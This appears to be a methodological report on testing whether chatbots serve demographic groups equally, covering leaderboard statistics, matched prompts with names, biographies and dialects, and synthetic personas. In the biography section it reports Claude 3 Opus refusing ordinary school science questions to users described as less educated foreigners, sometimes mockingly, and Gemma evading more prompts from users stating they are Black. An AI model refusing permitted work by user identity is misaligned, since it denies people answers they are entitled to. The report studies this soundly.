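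Estimating an adjustment for every model in every group would produce many large differences by luck. Petrova and colleagues therefore use partial pooling, which pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero. Each adjustment has the form

*u* = τ × (*z* − average *z* across the groups on that trait)

where *z* comes from a standard normal distribution and τ (tau) controls how large the adjustments tend to be. Age, ethnicity and politics each have their own τ, which the analysis estimates from the votes. If age bands differ consistently, τ for age grows and the age adjustments can be large. If they don't, it stays near zero and so do the adjustments.

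The pull depends on the amount of data. In a simplified version where τ is known, an adjustment keeps a fraction τ² / (τ² + *s*²) of its raw size, where *s* is its standard error. If τ is 0.10, a raw adjustment of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16 when *s* is 0.05 and to 0.04 when *s* is 0.20. Small groups have larger standard errors, so it takes much stronger evidence to move their rankings away from the average.

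The last step is census weighting. For each model, the analysis averages the age adjustments using each age band's share of the national population, and does the same for ethnicity and politics. The population-adjusted skill is

θ₁ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

This weighting needs only each group's share of the population, such as the share of people over 55, not the share of every combination of groups. Opposite adjustments can cancel out in the weighted averages, so a disagreement between groups may show up only in their separate rankings.

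Finally, the analysis pairs each model with each of the other 27 in a hypothetical match and gives it points equal to its chance of winning plus half its chance of tying. A model's score is its total points, out of a possible 27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and the analysis gave it a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28.

### The evidence for differences between groups

Splitting participants by age moved models furthest from their overall rank, by 2.8 places on average, about twice as far as splitting them by politics or ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked four places lower among the oldest participants than among the youngest in the US, and eight places lower in the UK. Comparing its first place among young Americans with its tenth among older Britons would overstate the age gap, since those groups also differ by country. Participants over 55 declared a tie for overall winner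 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35.

Some of the 2.8 places must be noise. Below the top two models, the scores' margins of error overlap, and many lower-ranked models are indistinguishable, so a tiny change in the votes can move one of them several places. Shuffling the age labels among participants and repeating the analysis would show how far the ranks move by chance, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Even so, noise alone probably doesn't explain why rankings differ most by age. HUMAINE has six age groups and eight each for ethnicity and politics, so the age groups are larger on average and their rankings should be steadier.

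The margins of error may also be too narrow. People could enter several tournaments and return for later rounds, but the formula for η has no term for individual taste. It therefore treats ten votes from one person like ten votes from ten people with the same traits, which overstates the independent evidence.

Partial pooling, by contrast, shrinks the estimated gaps. The analysis initially assumes that τ is probably small, with an average of about 0.08 and a 95% chance of being below 0.25. Tens of thousands of votes can outweigh this assumption. But all the models share one τ for each trait, so if 27 models suit every ethnic group equally well and one serves a single group badly, τ will stay small and the analysis will understate that model's problem. This caution is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a tester looking for harm should also report the group's raw result.

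A bigger problem is that the adjustments are added together, so the results can't show harm specific to a combination of traits. For example, suppose older Black, younger Black, older white and younger white participants form four equally large groups, and a model wins 10% of its comparisons in the first group and half in each of the others. The best additive fit gives it 20% among older Black participants, 40% among younger Black and older white participants, and 60% among younger white participants. This understates the problem in the first group and shows smaller problems in the next two that don't exist. In a real sample the affected group would usually be much smaller, and the fit would hide even more of its problem.

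Petrova and colleagues tested the additive assumption on tie rates. They calculated how much of the variation between combined groups came from the combination rather than from the separate traits. It was only 7% for age and politics in the US, but about 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where one combination's tie rate was 8.5 percentage points away from the additive prediction. Part of that is chance, since some British cells are tiny. The cell for Black supporters of Reform UK has 26 observations, so its tie rate has a standard error of roughly six points. The test also covers only how often people call a tie, so it could miss a chat model that is much less popular in one combination than the additive assumption predicts.

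HUMAINE considered adding terms for combinations of demographic groups but left them out, mainly because three-way combinations had a median of 105 observations and nearly half had fewer than 100. That is a fair reason, but without those terms, HUMAINE's rankings are not evidence that a model serves, for example, older Hispanic Republicans well.

All the participants were members of Prolific's panel in the US or the UK, and the census weights match the sample to those countries' populations, not to their chatbot users. If younger adults use chatbots more, the weights give older people more influence on the results than their share of chatbot users would. This weighting suits a tester who wants to know how a model would serve the whole public, but not a company that wants to know how it serves its customers.

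Prolific also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to its panel. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard and the company's participant pool on the same page, and a finding that volunteer leaderboards mislead helps promote paid recruitment. Prolific has released the votes, so other researchers can check part of the work, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* is one study that has used them. But Prolific does not release the conversations, so outsiders can't check whether older people preferred different models because they asked about different things.

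### The leaderboard in 2026

By June 2026 HUMAINE covered 51 models, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. The live leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers so readers don't read too much into small differences in rank. In a separate analysis of 49,383 votes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Fable 5 was fourth, and the previous leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had fallen to fifth. The official leaderboard uses a different method, so its order may differ slightly.

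In the same report, Prolific sorted the votes by style of judgement, for example whether a participant preferred one model on every question or chose it despite a weakness. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judged. Still, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, and the reverse is true for the Claude Opus and GPT chat models.

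Both findings can be true. Suppose that 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model A to model B. With equal numbers from each country, nationality explains less than 0.2% of the variation in individual votes, but the two countries rank the models in opposite orders. A small rank difference between groups is poor evidence that a model serves one of them badly, because most people in both may be about equally happy with it. Prolific's report is also more credible because it is inconvenient for the company, which sells demographically balanced samples.

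### What volunteer leaderboards can show

Arena, the largest source of votes in the earlier examples, relies on volunteers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena's data come from people who chose to use the site and then chose to vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which described the platform under its original name, says the users were probably mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government that opened to the public in October 2024. Like Arena, it ranks models by visitors' preferences, not by the accuracy of their answers.

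Arena and HUMAINE recruit users differently, which affects what those users talk about. About 30% of Arena's prompts are about programming and software. In HUMAINE, technical assistance made up 2.4% of conversations, and health was the most common subject. The two projects classified conversations differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Post-stratification could correct some of this if Arena's public data recorded who the voters were. The closest thing to a user trait in the data is the prompt's language, and preferences can differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* looked at the five pairs of models on which language groups disagreed most. For these pairs, two groups picked at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked, preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. A tester could reweight the votes by language, but not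 by age, education or experience with chatbots.

Volunteers' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that both replies were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individuals became stricter, not just that stricter people joined. Among votes with a clear winner, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024.

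Drift in users' verdicts over time can create a false gap between groups. If one group's votes came six months later than another's, its share of "both bad" verdicts would be about ten points higher for the same quality of service. Testers can avoid this by comparing groups within the same month. They can also include a few unchanged models throughout, as Chen and colleagues did to remove most of the drift.

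When two models are nearly tied, a very small number of votes can also decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change Arena's top model. The researchers searched for the most influential votes to remove, so losing the same number at random would have far less effect.

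### The dispute over Arena's rankings

A well-known critique of Arena is more about how it treats models than how it chooses voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Developers can collect the prompts sent to their models, so the large companies got more training data.

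Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. It said that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, that any developer could test private versions if there was capacity, and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. In the critique's simulations, it was about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about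 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

LMArena is right that chance could explain a 17-point difference between two scores, but a developer with many entries can exploit chance. The identical models' scores had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average. As LMArena says, new votes after release would remove this advantage, provided that the published score no longer depends on the old votes. For developers that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

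New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena's voters really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But Arena scores only show which model is best for the people who vote there. If those people are mostly enthusiasts, a developer that picks its release by Arena score may reject a version that would have served other users better. Neither the critique's five main recommendations nor LMArena's promised changes include recording who the voters are.

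## Testing with names, biographies and dialects in the prompt

Real users in different groups ask about different things, so even a careful sample may not show why one group gets worse answers. Testers can remove this difference by asking the model the same question several times and changing only what the prompt reveals about the user.

### The matched-prompt method

Social scientists have long used this approach to detect discrimination by people. In a 2004 experiment that Eloundou and colleagues cite as a precedent, two economists sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

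With a chat model, the test has four steps:

1. Choose questions whose best answer doesn't depend on who is asking, such as exam questions in science.
2. Write versions of each question that differ only in one *identity cue*, such as the user's name, a short biography or the dialect.
3. Put each version to the model in a new conversation and score all the answers by the same rule.
4. Ask again with the same cue, to see how much the answers vary by chance, and with other cues for the same group, to see whether the result holds for more than one name or biography.

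Testers usually send only the user's first message. They can't replay a whole conversation with a new name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

Repeating each prompt matters because chat models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions once with each of two names. The model is right for both names on 850 questions, wrong for both on 50, right only for the first name on 60 and right only for the second on 40. Its accuracy is 91% for the first name and 89% for the second.

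The result changed with the name on 100 questions, with 60 favouring one name and 40 the other. Asking twice with the *same* name might produce just as many changes, so the evidence about the names is the uneven split. If the name had no effect, each of those questions would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The two-point gap could still be chance, so the tester should run more questions or repeats.

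Some measures don't separate the effect of added user details from random variation in a model's answers. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on health and safety questions. Before each question they inserted a simulated conversation that revealed traits such as the user's first language, education or health insurance. One of their measures is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. But a model with a random 80% chance of answering each question correctly would score 20% on this measure even if the inserted conversation had no effect. Testers who use it should also ask the original questions twice and subtract the share of correct answers that become wrong on the second try.

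### Biographies before exam questions

The best-known test of this kind, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found very large gaps between groups of users. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which covers school science. They put a short biography before each question, or nothing as a control, and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or refused.

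The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, writes broken English, and likes fishing and repairing old cars.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus refused | GPT-4 refused | Llama 3 8B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
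| Educated American | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| Less educated American | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Educated foreigner | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused users whose biography described them as less educated foreigners three times as often as users without a biography. Either trait alone had little effect.

Many of the refusals concerned ordinary school science. Claude would not tell a user whose biography described a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing instead. Without a biography, it gave the correct answer (nuclear). Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.74% of the ones to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken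 English.

Alexei and the Boston neuroscientist differ in many ways, so a gap in accuracy between them can't be attributed to any one trait. A smaller experiment varied only education and country, keeping hobbies and other details the same. On SciQ, Claude answered 94.1% of questions correctly for an educated American, 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, though in the main one it was less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and non-native speakers.

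A fair test compares one biography with another, because comparing a biography with the no-biography control can exaggerate the effect of the user's identity. Llama's SciQ accuracy was 88.7% with no biography, 67.4% for the educated American and 66.0% for the less educated Iranian. The Iranian's result was almost 23 points below the control but less than two points below the American's, so most of the drop occurred with either biography.

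Results also depend on which biography is used. In a third experiment, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ for two other less educated Iranians, a man and a woman, compared with 69.3% for the one described above. All three biographies were meant to represent the same type of user, so one biography is too few to measure how a model serves a group.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that people seldom introduce themselves like this before asking a question. But they point out that a chatbot with a memory feature can store such details and use them in later conversations. They published the study at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but newer models have long since replaced all three that they tested, which makes the results weak evidence about current chatbots. The figures are still good evidence that a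 widely used model can fail one group badly.

### Stated identity and dialect

Most people never state their race to a chatbot, but some reveal it by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how stated identity and dialect affect two newer open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked each model to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English, with no biography.

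Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white, but dialect had no such effect. Qwen never refused a user.

Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 replies as refusals, but only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to half a sentence. But evasion rates varied widely. Gemma evaded about 29% of prompts from the man who said he was Black, and an average of about 19% from the other two who stated an identity. It evaded only 4% of prompts in plain standard English and 5% of those in African American English.

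As with Llama, much of the effect came from having a biography at all. The biographies also gave the user's job and the dialect prompts did not, so comparing stated identity with dialect also compares prompts with and without a job. The comparison between Black and white users is better controlled because those prompts differ by one word, but it covers a single sentence template on one fairly small model. Haq and Saldías also wrote only one artificial instruction for each dialect, and a real speaker's dialect would vary far more.

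### Non-native English

People writing in a second language reveal it in almost every message, even if they keep their biography private. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how this affects the answers they get. The researchers took real Chinese requests for help with writing tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a text, and had a language model translate each one into English several times. They varied the quality of the English on five scales, each from 1 to 4, taken from a rubric for grading learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation).

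Thirty-four open-weight models replied to the same 5,000 translations, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. A prompt that was one point better on one of the scales got a reply rated 0.04 to 0.14 points better, so going from the bottom to the top of one scale would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, making the model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they gave less organised text with a narrower vocabulary to users who wrote that way. This is a disadvantage for people who ask a chatbot for help because their English is limited.

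Part of the quality gap probably has little to do with English. The two scales with the largest effects are content and mechanics. Content measures how relevant and well developed the ideas are, and its lowest level calls for vague or insufficient ones. The rating model was also given a good translation of the original request, so it could mark a reply down for missing something that the weaker prompt had left out. However, people who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The effect of mechanics is harder to explain this way, because a misspelt request usually contains the same information as a correctly spelt one.

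The rating model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55), and a machine's imitation of a Chinese speaker's English may differ from how Chinese speakers actually write it. Tests that translate questions into another language have a similar weakness, because if the translation is poor, the results reflect the translator's mistakes as well as the model's ability in that language. Poole-Dayan et al. and OpenAI's researchers avoided this problem by testing only in English, so their results don't cover people who use a chatbot in Spanish or Arabic.

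### Names in ChatGPT conversations

Eloundou and colleagues used real chatbot requests, most of which are unlike exam questions or sentence openings. They collected 1.1 million different English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, mostly from late 2023, and sorted the common ones into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. They then generated new replies as if the user had a different name. The names suggested one of two genders and, in some comparisons, one of four races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

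ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory feature, which may save a name mentioned in conversation, or from what the user enters under "custom instructions" in their settings. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

GPT-4o compared most of the replies automatically, which also kept the conversations private. The researchers gave it a request and two replies without the names, and asked which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. They hid the names because, in early trials, GPT-4o called nearly any difference harmful when told who had received which reply, often even after they swapped the labels.

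The next step was to subtract chance differences. One request in the study asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that a share *p* of women and a share *q* of men get education projects, and the rest get engineering. Pick a woman's reply and a man's reply at random. The chance of the stereotypical pair (education for her, engineering for him) is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse pair is (1 − *p*)*q*. The net rate is

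*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

If everybody has a 50% chance of either reply, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If 60% of women and 40% of men get education projects, 36% of the pairs fit the stereotype and 16% reverse it, so the net rate is 20%.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model except possibly GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which the paper is inconsistent. The rate was highest for open-ended writing. When users asked for a story, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Stories make up only a small share of chats, so this problem again barely shows in the average. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender. GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's replies for accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities, and the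 ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, Eloundou and colleagues asked paid raters to compare pairs of replies from public collections of chats. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation with the raters' average of 0.86 for gender, 0.76 for Black and white names, 0.75 for Asian and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates of harmful stereotypes that GPT-4o found for Hispanic names are therefore weak evidence that people would find few such stereotypes. Even the gender correlation somewhat overstates how well GPT-4o agrees with people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of its ratings. In ordinary use, nearly all pairs have ratings close to zero and are harder to tell apart.

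GPT-4o also compared pairs of replies to the same request for subtler differences. It judged the reply to a female name to be the one with simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it judged the reply to a female name to be the one more likely to have a female main character 52.7% of the time. Human raters agreed much less with GPT-4o about which language was simpler (a correlation of 0.48), so users might not notice this difference.

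These results are reassuring about names, but they come from a company testing its own models with another of its models, on data that outsiders can't see. OpenAI did publish the system messages that give ChatGPT a user's profile, so that others can run similar tests. A bigger limitation is that the method changes only the name. If women and men phrase their requests differently, and the chatbot responds worse to one phrasing, swapping names won't reveal the difference.

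### Different cues for the same group

Researchers often treat names, dialects and stated identities as interchangeable ways to test for the same bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They wrote thousands of questions asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or somebody else had broken the law. GPT-5.2 and two small open models answered yes or no, or gave a number. Four kinds of cue suggested that the user was Black or white: a first name, a dialect (African American or standard English), an earlier conversation by a real person of that race, or a direct statement.

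For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They then checked whether two cues moved the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

| Cues compared, for the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
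| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The effect of names from one list almost perfectly predicted the effect of names from another, but poorly predicted the effect of dialect. The correlation between Black and white versions of the same cue was 0.98, compared with 0.66 between different cues for the same race. The answers therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signaled.

A high correlation doesn't rule out discrimination. If a model always suggested a salary $1,000 lower for Black users, the correlation between the groups would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues also compared average answers. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no gap between Black and white users, while dialect and stated race often did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones, so a tester who used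 only one cue could have reported bias in either direction.

One reason is that some cues are much weaker than others. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, identified Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race. It did so about 15% of the time from dialect, 5% to 12% from names and less than 2% from earlier conversations, because it nearly always guessed "white". Another reason is that cues also change other features of the prompt. The earlier conversations raised its reading level by about five school grades, which itself affected the answers.

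The way a chatbot receives the cue can also affect the results. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the same kind of name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions. But the tasks with the highest rates were largely the same, so either method could show developers which tasks to examine.

These findings limit the conclusions a test can support more than they undermine the method. A test with names directly measures whether a chatbot serves a user called Lakisha as well as one called Emily. To extend the result to Black and white users in general, a tester would need to know which cues those users actually give and how often. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and controlling for side effects such as reading level. If results differ between cues, reporting them separately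 is more informative than averaging them. The test by Tonneau and colleagues can't show which group got better advice, because the questions had no answer key.

### Answers in real users' accounts

A real account can combine many cues, including saved memories, past chats and settings. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They also ran the same prompts repeatedly on the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API with no user history.

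Answers varied much more across users' accounts than across repeated runs without a history. When asked to recommend five companies, the model named Tesla in 93% of runs without a history and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. All nine prompts that asked for recommendations showed the same pattern. On one medical exam question, users between them got all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the repeated runs.

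Most exam questions would probably show less variation than that last result, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose four benchmark questions on which the models already gave varying answers. Personalisation also may not explain all the extra variation. A consumer app may give the model different instructions from those in a developer connection, and people can make mistakes when copying answers. Asking some users to repeat the prompts with memory and chat history turned off would have helped to separate these causes.

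The participants were equally divided among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, but the published comparison pools them. It shows that answers differ between accounts, but not whether one group gets worse answers. For group-by-group testing, the main lesson is that a model without user history may be a poor stand-in for the product people use.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the variation without recruiting anyone. Adding an invented user profile to the prompt made recommendations vary more than in real accounts, while adding unrelated past chats made them vary less. Across ten invented users, the same model's score on 514 exam questions varied by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Invented profiles can therefore show that a score is unstable, but testers would have to adjust them to match real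 accounts before using them to estimate how much the score varies.

### Reducing the differences

Developers can reduce the effect of identity cues during training. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Across 19 sets of prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. One prompt was "What is 44:4". Before this stage, GPT-4o mini's reply to a user named Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its reply to a user named Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both replies said that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

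A company that can't retrain a model can remove the cue before the model answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, did this in two steps. First, a program finds statements of identity in the prompt, and a language model decides whether each one affects the information needed for the answer. Next, a language model rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant ones and answers the rewritten version. An optional third step adapts the style to the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed. (Whether a chatbot should adapt to a user's identity at all is a separate question.)

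The study tested 18 stated identities, such as "high school student" and "senior citizen", and measured the average distance of the 18 scores from their mean. For example, if three identities scored 80%, 82% and 84%, the distances would be 2, 0 and 2 points, with an average of 1.3. The method reduced this measure by an average of 77% across three open-weight models and four benchmarks.

The reduction was often large as a percentage but small in points. On TruthfulQA, the average distance for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.89 points to 0.15. The largest fall was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on a general-knowledge test, from 4.48 points to 0.25. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable. It reduced the differences on the general-knowledge test by 73% overall, but increased them by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

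A chatbot that refused to answer anyone would score equally for every group, so equal scores are only useful if the answers remain good. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Llama's answers with those it gave when prompts contained no identity, and the scores were nearly the same (80.5% and 80.3% on TruthfulQA). People who checked 500 rewritten prompts agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites. The mistakes included deleting "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

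This method works only on identities that users state, so it would not help somebody whose dialect or limited English affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on commercial chatbots. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tried to remove differences in phrasing by rewording prompts neutrally and generating several answers. The largest difference between the answers to any two groups fell from 0.28 to 0.22 on their scale, where zero means no difference. But they used small, older models, and a language model invented each group's way of writing, so the study is weak evidence that rewording would help real users.

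## Building simulated users and giving them the same tasks

Adding a name or a dialect to a prompt changes a single message. In a longer conversation, users also answer the model's questions, object to its advice or leave early, and each of these affects what the model does next. Simulated users let a tester study such differences without recruiting anyone, but the tester must choose their personas and tasks.

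### Drawing personas by probability

One approach is to create a population of personas by drawing their traits at random. The simplest method draws each trait separately, at its real-world frequency. If 20% of a population are under 15 and 15% have a university degree, separate draws would make about 3% of the personas children with degrees, even though the overall shares of children and graduates would be correct. Adding more traits makes such contradictions more likely. If each of 100 pairs of traits had an independent 3% chance of contradicting each other, fewer than 5% of personas would be free of contradictions.

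Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *MatrAIx* by drawing traits in order. They built 8.3 billion persona records that describe people by up to 1,290 traits, such as age, first language, risk tolerance and taste in food. Nearly all the records are synthetic, generated by a program that draws each trait only after the traits it depends on. For example, it draws a persona's education after its age, and its English proficiency after its first language and region. The researchers linked two traits when a source, such as a census or survey, reported one broken down by the other. They also reviewed by hand further links suggested by a language model.

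The chance of drawing a particular persona is the product of the chances of its traits, each given its parents:

P(persona) = P(trait 1 | its parents) × P(trait 2 | its parents) × … × P(trait 1,290 | its parents)

A trait without parents simply follows its shares in the whole population. For any other trait, the chance of a value *v* combines three terms:

P(*v* | parents) = π(*v*) × *r*(*v*) × *m*(*v*) / *T*

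The *prior*, π(*v*), is the value's share of the whole population. The *adjustment*, *r*(*v*), raises or lowers that share based on the parents. The *compatibility* term, *m*(*v*), is 0 if a rule forbids the combination and 1 otherwise. *T* is the sum of π × *r* × *m* over all the trait's values, so dividing by it makes the chances add up to 1.

The adjustment compares the value's share among people with a given parent trait, *q*(*v*), with its share of everyone. With two such comparisons, it is

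*r*(*v*) = [*q*₁(*v*) / π(*v*)]^λ₁ × [*q*₂(*v*) / π(*v*)]^λ₂

The exponents λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each comparison counts. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each share to avoid dividing by zero. Because the adjustment is separate from the compatibility term, it makes unusual people rare but still possible, and only a rule can exclude them.

### One trait by hand

Li and colleagues give an example calculation of English proficiency for a persona from North America whose first language is English. They use made-up numbers and set both exponents to 1.

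| Proficiency | Everyone (π) | First language English (*q*₁) | North Americans (*q*₂) | *r* | *m* | π × *r* × *m* | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.178 | 1 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.680 | 1 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 9.333 | 1 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

In the last row, native proficiency is four times as common among people whose first language is English as among everyone (0.60 / 0.15), and 2.33 times as common among North Americans (0.35 / 0.15). Multiplying these ratios gives an adjustment of 9.33, and multiplying that by the prior of 0.15 gives 1.40. The four rows add up to 1.873, so the final probability of native proficiency is 1.40 / 1.873, or 74.7%. A rule removes "none", because somebody whose first language is English must speak some English.

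The multiplication treats language and region as separate pieces of evidence, but they overlap because most North Americans have English as their first language. Once we know a persona's first language, its region should count for less than it does in the formula. Smaller exponents can correct for this. Setting both to ½ would lower the chance of native proficiency from 75% to 50%. No single source reports proficiency for every combination of language and region, so it is hard to check which figure is more accurate. The choice of exponents could therefore greatly change how many personas with limited English a tester gets.

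### Four calibrated traits

Li and colleagues released a selection of about one million personas, of which 400,000 are synthetic. The other 599,847 come from human sources rather than random draws, mainly Wikipedia biographies, a survey of software developers, Amazon reviews and the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. People with Wikipedia biographies are not typical, so the researchers chose the synthetic records to make up for the imbalance.

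They did this for four traits: age, region, gender identity, and whether the person lives in a city, a small town or the countryside. The number of synthetic records wanted for a value is

wanted = target share × (*H* + 400,000) − *h*

where *H* is the number of human-based records in which the trait is known and *h* is the number that have the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500,000 human-based records state a region, 300,000 of them are from North America and the target is 5%. The formula gives 0.05 × 900,000 − 300,000, or −255,000. Nobody can add a negative number of records, so North Americans would remain far too common. Li and colleagues describe their result as a best-effort match and publish the remaining mismatches.

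Matching single traits also doesn't ensure that the combinations are right. If half of a population is young and half lives in cities, a set of personas could match both figures and still contain no older city dwellers. The links between traits make such an extreme result unlikely, but the researchers did not calibrate combinations, and they did not calibrate the other 1,286 traits in this way.

Drawing personas by probability is therefore different from probability sampling of real users. The personas come from a model of the population, and Li and colleagues state that the result is not a probability sample of real people. Generating billions of records doesn't help, because they reproduce the model's assumptions more precisely, including any that are wrong.

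### Group differences that arise by chance

A large set of personas with many traits makes it easy to find differences between groups, but many of those differences will be accidental. Li and colleagues had GPT 5.5 play 1,000 simulated users, who asked the same chatbot for a meal plan and then rated how likely they were to follow it. About half gave a rating of 7, the most common answer, but the share was 66% among parents whose children had left home and 46% among people who were changing careers.

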